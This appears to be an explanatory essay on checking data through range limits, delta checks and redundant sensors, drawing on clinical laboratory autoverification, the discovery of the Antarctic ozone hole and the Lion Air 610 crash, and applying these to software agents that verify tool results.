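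Of the specimens the final system held, 70.0% had broken a limit, 26.0% had failed the delta check, 3.6% had an instrument or quality-control alert, and 0.4% had broken a logical rule. The system applied the logical rules last, so earlier checks had probably already stopped many of the odd specimens these rules would have caught. When the laboratory ran the logical rules for a week, they flagged 75 of 5,668 specimens (1.3%), and specialists agreed that none of the 75 fitted normal thyroid function.

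At the Turkish hospital, the computer released 71% of individual results but only 21% of complete tubes, because a tube passes only if every result from it does. Çinpolat cites a calculation for a healthy person who has 20 tests. If each normal range covers 95% of healthy people and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result falls outside is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An agent that checks 20 fields in a tool return has the same problem. If it is to raise false alarms on only 5% of correct returns, each check can flag only about 0.26% of correct values.

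Çinpolat did not compare the computer's decisions with a person's for every sample, so nobody knows how many wrong results this system released.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

To set its first limits for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, the Turkish laboratory widened the normal range by the largest measurement error it would tolerate. During testing, small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or a change in the water's conductivity, slightly altered some results. The altered values stayed within the limits and close enough to the patients' previous results, so the computer kept approving them until staff noticed the problem in a manual review.

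The laboratory went back to using the normal range as its limit, but this only partly fixes the problem. A sodium result that is slightly too high will still pass if it falls inside the normal range. A fault that shifts many results a little is easier to see in their average, and Çinpolat lists the lack of monitoring of averages among the system's shortcomings.

In Beijing, some limits were too narrow. The system released results for T3, a thyroid hormone, only between 0.70 and 1.65 nanograms per millilitre, although the laboratory's normal range was 0.66 to 1.92. It therefore held a normal result of 1.8. Staff reviewed 381 held specimens and found that 36 had been held only because of such limits.

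Sometimes no single limit works. The Turkish computer released only 47.9% of glucose results, mainly because it often had no record of whether the patient had fasted, and a value that is normal after a meal is high for a patient who has fasted. An agent that checks a shop's daily sales has the same difficulty if it has no record of which days were public holidays.

### Learning the rules from data

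A machine learning model can weigh many values together instead of checking each against a separate limit. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, compared both approaches on 12,641 blood counts from a Thai hospital. The hospital's fixed rules flagged 89% of the counts that needed review, but also 54% of those that didn't. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, flagged 95% of the counts that needed review and 19% of those that didn't. It relied most on three of the analyser's own warning flags, so it mainly made better use of signals the laboratory already had.

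About 31% of these counts needed review, far more than the usual share of wrong tool returns. XGBoost's alarms were justified 70% of the time. If only 1 result in 1,000 were wrong, the same detection rates would mean that about 1 alarm in 200 was justified.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews other systems of this kind. One released 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. Another could find unusual combinations of results even when every value was within its limits. GPT-4, a general language model, was worse than trained staff at recognizing simulated specimens contaminated with IV fluid.

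The review also describes how a model can seem more accurate than it is after retraining, because the data for the new version includes human verdicts that the previous version influenced. An agent's log of accepted results has the same flaw if nobody has checked those results independently.

### The ozone hole and the flagged satellite data

Limits can also delay the discovery of something real. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply each spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring the same region since 1978. A teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, still gives the popular explanation for the delay, which is that NASA's scientists had told their computer "to ignore readings that were outside the expected range".

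Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, called it a myth that the software had discarded low ozone readings, in a letter in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, but kept them. The limit was reasonable, since nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden rise in flags.

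*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the low values were also outside the range the software could handle. It calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered only 200 to 650 units. The team quickly ruled out a faulty satellite and compared its values with the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal level of about 300 units. The station's value was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

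The limit therefore worked as intended, and the false reading from the ground delayed the team by a few months. NASA was also processing its data about nine months late. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin (2017) mainly blames poor communication. The British wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm their readings, but the letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data.

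Farman gave a different account in an interview, which a reader quoted in a comment below Gavin's article. He said that NASA had flagged about 70% of its October data and that nobody was looking. The conference summary is strong evidence that someone was looking, since the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared.

NASA may have missed an earlier and better chance to notice the low ozone readings. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting where the software had failed on data from 1970 and 1971. Results below the lower limit, which he remembers as 200 units, came mostly from the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter.

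An agent should keep the values it flags and count them by source and time. If the flags cluster in one place or season, they point to a systematic fault or a real change, either of which deserves investigation. Random faults would scatter them more widely. The data-loading system in *Schemas That Hold* (2026) set aside 32,453 rows as duplicates. Their values differed, which showed that the rows were sound and the database lacked a column needed to tell them apart.

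### The same checks on a tool return

Most of the laboratory's checks have a counterpart for agents.

| Laboratory check | Check for an agent | Result to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument flag | Error codes and warnings | A table with the note "partial results" |
| Measurement range | Limits in the tool's documentation | A distance beyond a sensor's stated reach |
| Specimen damage | Quality of the input | An amount read from a blurred scan |
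| Limits | Types, units and physical bounds | A patient four metres tall, or a temperature in °F where the agent asked for °C |
| Critical value | Results that would trigger a costly action | A zero balance that would close an account |
| Related results | Totals and parts, dates in order, row counts | A delivery dated before its order |

Row counts deserve particular attention because databases often return the wrong set of records without an error message. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 failed without an error message at least once. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of 14 databases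 returned fewer than requested without a warning. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent treated a list of contacts as filtered when it had received all 415.

Such a count is a positive whole number in the right format, so a limit check may have nothing to object to. Dip and colleagues test it with extra queries that must fit together:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. If an agent queries the number that passed and then the number that failed, it should get 90 and 30, which add up to 120. If the database ignores the quality condition in the first query, it returns 120 instead of 90, and the sum is 150. If it ignores the condition in both queries, the sum is 240. In either case, the sum doesn't match the catalogue's total.

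In the main test, seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with a quiet fault. When the surrounding software ran this check and withheld any count that failed, the rate fell to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on fault-free tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 89.4% to zero. With only a warning, the open models were still wrong in 70.1% of runs, so withholding the result matters as much for agents as in a laboratory. The rate fell because agents said they could not determine the count. They gave the correct count in only 2.4% of faulty runs, down from 16.4%.

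A simpler check, in which software rejected any filter name missing from the database's published list, recovered more answers. On nine real databases, agents with slightly wrong documentation gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time without the check and 21.0% with it. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably because the rejection often showed the agent the permitted names.

Software can also learn checks from past results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derived rules from error-free runs, for example that a price which has always been positive must be positive. The rules flagged 79.6% of planted faults and 1.39% of correct results. If 1 result in 1,000 were wrong, about 5% of the flagged results would actually be wrong. Detection fell to 46% for kinds of fault that the rules were not designed to catch. When Dip and colleagues tried rules of this type on wrong counts,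 the rules flagged an error in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones.

Passing such checks is limited evidence that a result is right. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), the checks on a data-analysis agent rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one set were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another. Some checks ran before the query and others on its result, but all relied on the same definitions of business terms, so an error in a definition could go undetected.

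A check may also never run. *Silent Success* (2026) examines nine failures that went unnoticed, including a release gate that passed software without running its checks. A single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of them. Rimac and colleagues tell laboratories to test every rule before relying on it, using simulated results just below, at and just above each limit, plus absurd and missing values. A developer could do the same with an agent's checks.

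### A sales query that returns half its rows

Suppose a garden furniture company asks an agent for its March sales. There were 2,000 orders, worth £97,400 in total. The agent requests up to 5,000 rows, but the order service returns at most 1,000 at a time and gives no warning. The service sorts orders by customer name, so the missing orders are spread over the whole month. The agent adds up the rows and gets £48,600.

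| Check | What the agent finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Type and unit | Every amount is a number in pounds | Pass |
| Limit on each order | £4 to £310, with £1 to £2,000 permitted | Pass |
| Dates | All in March, and no delivery before its order | Pass |
| Arithmetic in each order | Quantity × price = amount | Pass |
| Limit on the monthly total | £48,600, with £40,000 to £150,000 permitted | Pass |
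| Rows against a separate count | 1,000 rows, but a count of 2,000 | **Fail** |

Even the consistency checks within each order pass, because the orders that arrived are correct. Comparing the total with the sum of the rows wouldn't help either, since the agent calculated the total from those rows. The agent needs a number that doesn't depend on the rows it received, such as a separate count or the total in the company's accounts.

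The separate count could also be cut off at 1,000, so the agent can split the month and count each part. The service reports 980 orders for 1–15 March and 1,000 for 16–31 March, though the true count for the second period is 1,020. The parts add up to 1,980, which contradicts the 1,000 reported for the whole month. The round number is also a clue, because a cut-off list often ends at exactly 1,000 and a true monthly count rarely does.

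Data agents can end up with too few rows or too many. One agent in *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, left out two sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated everything that followed. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent combined files that had no column headings and produced 260 times as many rows as it should have. No error message appeared, but a rule that flagged any growth beyond fivefold caught the mistake on a sample of 100 rows.

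### Which results an agent can check this way

Limits work best for stable quantities with known bounds, such as human height, percentages or the temperature of a cold store. The developer can write these bounds into the software around the agent, so that values are checked even if the agent fails to do it.

Consistency checks suit any tool that can count, list or add. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public databases and found that 61 allow at least one exact check. These include all 43 searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 lookups of a single record. The formula for counts needs some care, because a sample with no recorded quality status may be missing from both "passed" and "not passed", and a live database can change between two queries. The formula also can't detect a well-formed question about the wrong thing, such as a request for the wrong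 Harbour Dental's invoices, because those invoices will still add up.

Many quantities have no natural range. A video may get 50 views or 50 million, and a limit wide enough for both would catch almost no errors. A related value can narrow the range. For example, a shop can't have more buyers than visitors. But some quantities have no related value to check against.

Open-ended text is even harder to check. An agent can check that a quotation appears in the source, or that the dates in a summary are in order, but a false claim can pass both checks. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the summary that attributed the wrong mechanism to the Transformer had the right length and format and contained no impossible numbers.

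## Checking a result against the previous one

An agent can use earlier values to set a separate range for each thing it monitors. No fixed limit on view counts suits every video, but a video that had 4,000 views yesterday should not have 12 today. Laboratories make the same kind of comparison in the delta check, which flags a result that differs from the same patient's last one by more than a set amount, even if both results are normal.

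The check works because one person's results vary less over time than results vary between people. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. A level of 150 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) is not unusual in a hospital, where many patients have kidney disease, but very surprising in a patient who had 70 the day before.

According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020), Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed the delta check in 1974 to find specimens labelled with the wrong patient's name. Ladenson's *Patients as their own controls* (1975) described a computer that ran the check on every test in the chemistry laboratory of a 1,200-bed hospital. After 22 months, Ladenson concluded that misidentified specimens were a serious problem and that the other quality controls then in use did not detect the errors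 the delta check could find. Most of those controls tested the analyser, which measures a mislabelled specimen as accurately as any other.

### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 80 to 100 µmol/L in four days. Hong and colleagues list four common ways to express the change.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 100 − 80 | 20 µmol/L |
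| Percentage change | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |
| Difference per day | 20 ÷ 4 | 5 µmol/L per day |
| Percentage change per day | 25% ÷ 4 | 6.25% per day |

Percentages exaggerate changes in small numbers. Bilirubin that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 milligrams per decilitre has doubled, although both values are normal. The same change also gives a different percentage in each direction, since a rise from 80 to 120 is 50% and the fall back to 80 is 33%. Many laboratories therefore set separate limits for rises and falls.

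Dividing the change between two results by the time between them suits quantities that drift, but it can hide a swapped specimen. Two people's blood differs as much after a month as after a day, yet a 60% difference spread over 30 days is only 2% per day. Likewise, an agent should use a rate to check a water meter, which should advance a little each day, but the undivided change to check whether it has opened another customer's file.

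### Setting the limit

One way to set a limit is to look at how much results have changed in the past. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, took a year of inpatient results from a Barcelona hospital and calculated the percentage change between each result and the patient's previous one. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of these changes. For creatinine, 26,570 pairs of results gave limits of −25% and +40%. The limits for sodium, which the body controls tightly, were −4% and +4%, while those for the liver enzyme AST were −54% and +144%.

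The other way is to calculate how far two results can differ when nothing has happened. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference that normal variation is unlikely to explain:

RCV = √2 · *z* · √(CVa² + CVi²)

- CVa is the analytical variation, the scatter of repeated measurements of the same material, as a percentage of their average.
- CVi is the within-person variation, the natural fluctuation of a stable person's level around its own average, also as a percentage.
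- *z* sets how strict the limit is. With *z* = 1.96, about 5% of stable patients will exceed it by chance, and with *z* = 2.58 about 1%.
- √2 is there because both results vary, which makes their difference more variable than either result alone.

Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, used a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7% for creatinine at a university hospital in Ankara. The two sources of variation combine to

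√(2.5² + 4.7²) = √28.34 ≈ 5.3%

and with *z* = 1.96 the limit is

√2 × 1.96 × 5.3% ≈ 15%

A rise from 80 to 90 µmol/L (12.5%) is therefore within normal variation, and a rise from 80 to 100 (25%) is not. To reduce false alarms, Yilmaz and colleagues chose *z* = 2.58, which gives a limit of 19%.

Even so, 17% of their pairs exceeded the limit in a week when frequent control measurements showed that the analysers were working. Hong and colleagues had the same problem in Seoul, where they tried the method on 491,699 pairs of inpatient results for 17 tests. The table compares the creatinine limits from the three hospitals, using only inpatient figures for Seoul.

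| Hospital and method | Limit for creatinine | Pairs outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara, RCV with *z* = 2.58 | ±19% | 17% |
| Seoul, RCV with *z* = 1.96 | ±21% | 15.9% |
| Seoul, RCV with *z* = 2.58 | ±27% | 8.2% |
| Barcelona, percentiles | −25% to +40% | 10%, by design |
| Seoul, the laboratory's existing limit | −36% to +50% | 2.1% |

The formula is sound, but the values of CVi come mostly from studies of healthy people. Illness, treatment and recovery cause real changes in hospital patients' results. Glucose was the worst case in Seoul, with 35.3% of inpatient pairs outside a limit that only 1% of pairs from stable people should exceed. Percentile limits avoid this problem because they include the effects of illness, but they fix in advance the proportion of results flagged. Limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles flag 10% of results, however many mistakes the laboratory makes.

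Hong and colleagues tried ignoring pairs in which both values were normal. This cut the share of cholesterol pairs flagged from 13.2% to 2.3%, but barely reduced it for glucose. It also misses any swap between two patients whose results are both normal, which the check was partly meant to catch.

### Quantities that identify a person

A swapped specimen is easiest to detect from quantities that stay almost constant in each person but differ widely between people. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, expresses this as the index of individuality, CVi/CVg, which is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people. When the index is low, a person's own previous value is a much better guide than the normal range. In their later rules for automatic release, Rimac and colleagues advise laboratories to set delta checks only for tests that have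 a low index and that doctors order often.

The classic example of this check uses mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of a person's red blood cells. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize swapped blood samples from the change between two blood counts, simulating the swaps by exchanging patients' results. A model that used only the change in MCV found 74.5% of the swaps and wrongly flagged about 8% of the genuine pairs. A model that instead used haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, found 67% and wrongly flagged about 15%.

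Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 43 wrong reports from their laboratory's records. In 31 of them, fluid from an intravenous drip had got into the blood sample, and in 12 the specimen carried the wrong patient's name. Not every report included every test.

| Quantity | Limits | Drip contamination flagged | Wrong name flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | −19% to +22% | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
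| Albumin | −17% to +21% | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| Creatinine | −25% to +40% | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Glucose | −37% to +68% | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Haemoglobin | −18% to +20% | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| MCV | −4% to +4% | 6 of 30 | 4 of 12 |

Glucose is useful for detecting contamination because many IV drips contain sugar, but it is poor for detecting swaps because everyone's glucose goes up and down. MCV is poor for detecting contamination because diluting blood hardly changes the size of its cells. MCV detected only four of the twelve swaps, which is disappointing for the textbook choice, but twelve cases are too few to overturn the results of the much larger simulation.

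When an agent looks up a value repeatedly, it should also store a few fields that never change and compare those with the previous result. Suppose it looks up the balance of Harbour Dental every month, and one month it opens the account of another company with the same name. A different balance wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the balance changes anyway. The company's registration number should be identical every time, so any change means that the agent has the wrong record or that somebody has edited it.

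### What the Barcelona result is worth

In Barcelona, no single limit flagged more than 64% of the errors, but when Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro applied all the limits together, every wrong report was flagged by at least one. Five quantities were enough: potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the errors were in the records only after staff had noticed something odd and asked for a second specimen. Staff would probably have missed an error that changed the results only slightly, and it would then have been left out of the test. The test therefore shows only that the limits catch errors the existing procedure had already caught.

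The study also left out the false alarms, because it applied the limits only to wrong reports. Each limit flags 10% of results by design, so if the five quantities changed independently, the share of correct reports with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In reality some of them rise and fall together, which should lower the figure, but a laboratory would still have to review a large part of its work. Requiring two or three flags at once would reduce reviews but would miss some errors.

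Many results have no previous value to be checked against. In Barcelona, only 46–63% of results had a previous value from the same patient, even though the patients were inpatients, who are tested frequently.

### What happened after 4,505 alarms

Evidence on false alarms has to come from studies that start with the alarms. In *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), 49 laboratories recorded what they did about delta check alerts and what they found. They reported 6,541 alerts from 4,505 episodes, where an episode is one occasion of testing that set off at least one alert.

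They found a testing problem in 234 episodes, or about 5%. Interference from substances such as the contents of burst blood cells accounted for 77, contamination for 62, clotting for 51 and the analyser itself for 5. Only 12 episodes (0.3%) revealed a mislabelled specimen, the error Nosanchuk and Gottmann had designed the check to catch. Usually the result differed because the patient had changed, through illness, treatment or a blood transfusion. In 55.8% of episodes the laboratory reported the result as it stood.

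The 5% is probably a slight underestimate, because laboratories did not investigate every alarm. In an article on the study, Ford (2015) reports that a tenth of the laboratories took no action in almost 80% or more of cases. The study also could not count errors that set off no alarm.

According to Ford, investigated alarms revealed a problem 14% of the time for potassium and 11.9% for sodium, but only 2.5% for creatinine. Creatinine still did well at exposing swaps in Barcelona, because a swap usually changes it. But kidney disease also changes it and is much more common than a swap, so a creatinine alarm is less likely to reveal a problem. Episodes with several alerts also revealed more problems than those with one.

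Karger (2017), in *To Delta Check or Not to Delta Check That Is the Question*, attributes the low yield to barcodes and automation. They have removed most of the errors that the check was meant to find, while patients' results still change as much as they ever did. At her laboratory in Minnesota, technicians saw so many flags that they routinely ignored some of them.

An agent that can recheck values with little effort can tolerate such a low yield. But if it passes every alarm to an employee, the employee will soon behave like Karger's technicians.

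### Models trained on swapped results

A trained model can combine the changes in many quantities, which should distinguish swapped results from illness better than checking each quantity against its own limit. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews the early studies, most of which simulated errors by exchanging patients' results. In one study, half the cases were swaps, and eight models judged 86.5–92.1% of the cases correctly, compared with 77.8% for 50 laboratory professionals. In another, 44% of a model's alarms were correct, compared with 0.4% for ordinary delta checks.

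Results on live data were more modest. When researchers ran one such model on a laboratory's incoming results, it raised 217 alarms. They looked into 23, and most of those had an ordinary explanation, such as dialysis, which cleans the blood and changes many values at once.

Sürmeli and colleagues made their simulated swaps more realistic by exchanging results only between patients on the same ward within the same 24 hours, when a nurse might confuse two tubes. Using nine blood count values, their model was good at ranking swapped pairs above genuine ones. But at a setting that caught 80% of swaps, only about 17% of its alarms would be right if 0.5% of specimens were swapped.

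Nobody knows whether 0.5% is the right figure. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.3 swaps per 1,000 specimens, about three quarters of them undetected. *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (Graham and Master, 2025) cites a rate of about 1 in 3,500. At that lower rate, only about 1% of alarms from the same model at the same setting would be correct. Clinicians at Graham and Master's children's hospital in Philadelphia wanted about 20% of alerts to be true before they would act on them.

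The most convincing test used real errors. *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) ran a model on 38,187 blood counts from a public hospital over 22 weeks, all of which had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. Each week, the researchers tested the blood group and other red-cell markers of the five specimens the model ranked as most suspicious. Of these 110 specimens, 12 (10.9%) contained another patient's blood.

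Although that success rate is low for an alarm, it is impressive for a search, since the routine checks had missed all 12 swaps. The test cannot show how many more swaps were among the other 38,077 specimens. Its design would suit an agent that can check only a limited number of results, because the agent would just pick the five most suspicious results each week and wouldn't need to set a threshold for doubt.

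Graham and Master tested their model without knowing which blood samples had really been swapped. Their hospital had begun requiring staff to scan the barcodes on both the patient and the tube when drawing blood, which other hospitals had shown to reduce swaps. They trained the model on simulated swaps, then ran it on real results from before and after the change. The rate of predicted swaps dropped clearly, though not to zero. The scanners should have made no difference if the model had mainly been detecting illness.

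### A fault that shifts many results at once

A delta check on one patient can't distinguish an instrument error from a change in the patient. If many patients' results rise on the same morning, the instrument is a much more likely cause. Yilmaz and colleagues used this idea to build an alarm for creatinine. For each new result with a previous one from the past year, the software records +1 if the value has risen by more than 19%, −1 if it has fallen by more than 19%, and 0 otherwise. It then averages the scores of the latest 20 such patients. An alarm goes off if the average is above 35% or below −30% three times in a row.

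Illness affects this measure less than it affects single checks. On an ordinary day some patients get worse while others get better, so their scores cancel out, but a faulty instrument shifts everyone's scores in the same direction.

To test the method, Yilmaz and colleagues took 5,484 real results in 55 batches and raised or lowered every value in a batch by 15%. This error is smaller than the 19% limit, but it still pushes many results over it. For example, raising the values by 15% turns a 3.5% rise in a patient's creatinine into a 19% rise. With the variation given above, about a third of stable patients would show a rise of at least 3.5% before the error was added. The method detected the error in 96% of cases. The median delay was 18 minutes, by which time the laboratory had measured about 30 patients' specimens.

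It also gave a false alarm in 8 of the 55 batches without an added error. Since the batches came from a single week, that is roughly one false alarm a day. The laboratory considers this acceptable because a specialist can look into an alarm in about five minutes. Performance on new data could be worse, because Yilmaz and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same week of results. They also applied the error to all four analysers at once. If only one went wrong, normal results from the other three would dilute the signal, so they recommend a separate count for each analyser.

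This kind of monitor might have helped the Turkish laboratory whose limits kept letting slightly altered electrolyte results through. It would also suit an agent that tracks many items through one tool. If one product's price rises by 15% overnight, the shop may have raised it, but if 300 of 500 prices rise that much, the feed may have started to include sales tax. A real shared cause can produce the same pattern, such as a general price rise or, in the laboratory, a group of patients from one clinic. When the alarm goes off, the agent should check the tool before discarding any prices.

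### When the earlier value is the wrong one

A failed delta check shows that two values disagree, and either one may be wrong. Ford reports that 23.8% of the testing problems in the 49-laboratory study involved the previous specimen, yet the laboratories examined the current specimen 36 times more often. The true share could be higher, since staff were unlikely to find faults in specimens they rarely examined. Schifman suggested to Ford that retrieving an old tube was too much trouble.

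When laboratories drew fresh blood, 69.4% of the new specimens failed the delta check again. Many of those patients' values had no doubt really changed. But a wrong earlier value would also make new specimens fail, because every correct result after it would differ from it.

An agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the agent at the garden furniture company accepted £48,600 as the total for March, when the order service had returned only half the orders. The company then removes the row limit, and the April query correctly returns £101,000. This is a rise of 108%, so the check fails. If the agent examines only the April figure, it will repeat the query, get £101,000 again and perhaps conclude that the order service is now counting orders twice. It should also rerun the March query. This is easier for the agent than for a laboratory, because databases often keep old records. A sensor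 can't repeat a past measurement, so the agent has to rely on the readings it recorded at the time.

A third value can show which of the two was wrong. The baby with suspected pancreatitis had successive lipase results of 51, 858 and 41, which suggests that the 858 was wrong. If the third value had been close to 858, either the baby's lipase had really risen or the 51 was wrong, and results from before the 51 could help decide which.

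Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, looked for specimens diluted by drip fluid, in which haemoglobin, platelets and white cells all fall together and then recover in the next specimen. They trained models on simulated dilutions at two American institutions and compared the models' results with expert reviews of 1,000 real sets of three results at each. At a strict setting, experts judged about 81% of the flagged results to be contaminated, but the models detected only 35–40% of the contaminated ones.

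They then ran the models on all the suitable results from 2024 and flagged about 2% of them. Doctors had received these results with no comment attached. The researchers estimated that 6–9% of the transfusions they could assess may have been unnecessary, because a diluted specimen had made the patient seem short of blood.

The third value comes too late to prevent a hasty decision, and the decision can make that value less useful as evidence. A transfusion raises haemoglobin, so the next result will be higher whether the low one was right or wrong. When patients had received a transfusion before the third specimen, only 53–55% of the models' flags were correct. Similarly, if an agent orders more stock because a count came back low, the next count will be higher whether or not the first was correct. The agent learns more if it repeats the reading before it acts.

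### What an agent needs for a delta check

This check first requires an earlier value that the agent can trust. The agent should record where each stored value came from and whether anything independent has confirmed it. If it compares each new result only with the last one that passed, it can miss an error that grows slowly, because each change is small enough to pass. Also comparing the result with the last confirmed value would reveal the error.

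Even when the previous record is trusted, a delta check detects a fault only when it begins or ends, not while it persists. If the order service had cut off the lists for both February and March at 1,000 rows, the two totals would have been about the same and the agent would have seen nothing odd.

Both values must also belong to the same entity and come from the same kind of measurement. The agent should match records by a permanent identifier, because different entities can share a name, as the two Harbour Dentals do. Yilmaz and colleagues excluded patients whose previous result came from a different analytical system. An agent should be just as careful when a tool's version has changed or when only one of the figures includes tax.

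The agent also has to know how much the quantity normally varies. It can borrow the laboratory's formula. A database that returns the same number each time for the same question has a CVa of zero, so only natural variation counts. If a shop's weekly sales usually vary by 8% around a steady level, the limit with *z* = 1.96 is

√2 × 1.96 × 8% ≈ 22%

A fall from £24,000 to £19,500 (19%) would pass, but a fall to £12,000 would not. With a long enough record, the agent can instead use percentiles of past changes, which also cover the shop's unusual weeks. A few dozen changes are too few for this, because only two or three of them would lie beyond each limit. The agent should not apply one shop's limit to another, since a kiosk's sales may vary far more than a supermarket's.

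Finally, the limit depends on the time between the two values. The air in a closed cold store can't warm by 20 °C in a minute, but it can in a day without power. The interval matters little for creatinine. Yilmaz and colleagues accepted previous results up to a year old because other studies had found that a person's normal variation hardly grows over that time. For seasonal quantities, the most recent value may not be the best comparison. A garden furniture company, for example, should compare March with the previous March rather than with February.

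An agent that checks the same accounts, sensors or products every day can meet all of these conditions, but one that answers one-off questions usually can't, because it has never looked up the value before.

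## Comparing several sensors or sources

An agent can check a value it has never looked up before by comparing it with a second source. In aircraft, several sensors measure the same quantity and a computer compares their readings. This method needs no fixed limits or past values, but it can fail when the sources fail together.

### Two sensors

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side in a cold store, and one reads 4.1 °C while the other reads 9.6 °C. At least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. Smaller differences can be normal. If each thermometer's readings scatter independently around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57 °C, so they should differ by more than 1.1 °C only about 5% of the time.

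Aircraft alerts also require the difference to last. On the Boeing 737-800, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, a message appears when the left and right airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least five seconds. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reports that on one flight the right-hand instruments showed an altitude 2,000 feet lower and a speed 30 to 40 knots lower than the left. The alerts revealed the disagreement, but the captain had to judge for himself that his side was correct.

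### Lion Air 610

A second sensor can't reveal a fault in the first unless something compares their readings. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The plane's automatic system for pushing the nose down, MCAS, originally acted on only one of the two sensors.

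On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). KNKT's official *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The crew of the previous flight had similar problems after mechanics installed that sensor, but the entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. The investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors because it left MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input" (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*). The FAA (2022), the American regulator, put the single sensor first in its list of safety issues, followed by the way MCAS repeated its commands.

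MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it can push the nose down only once per event, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. An alert for disagreeing sensors, previously part of an optional gauge, is now standard.

When the two sensors disagree, the new software stops acting on either instead of working out which is right. This is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. An agent that gets two different stock counts can likewise postpone an order. But an agent that controls a cold store's cooling needs some way to decide between conflicting readings, because leaving the cooling as it is may also spoil the stock.

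### Three sensors and a vote

With three sensors, a computer can follow the majority, and a simple way to do this is to take the median, or middle value. If three thermometers read 3.8, 4.1 and 25.0 °C, the median is 4.1 °C, while the average is 11.0 °C, which none of them measured. One extreme reading can shift the average by any amount, but it can't move the median outside the range of the other two readings.

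Airbus uses a different rule on the A321, according to the German air accident investigation bureau's report on an incident near Pamplona (BFU, 2015). The flight control computers average the readings from the three angle-of-attack sensors and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average. As long as they accept sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two in further calculations.

If each sensor gives a wrong value on 1 flight in 1,000 and the faults are independent, the chance that at least two of three are wrong on the same flight is

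3*e*² − 2*e*³ ≈ 3 × 0.001² = 3 in a million

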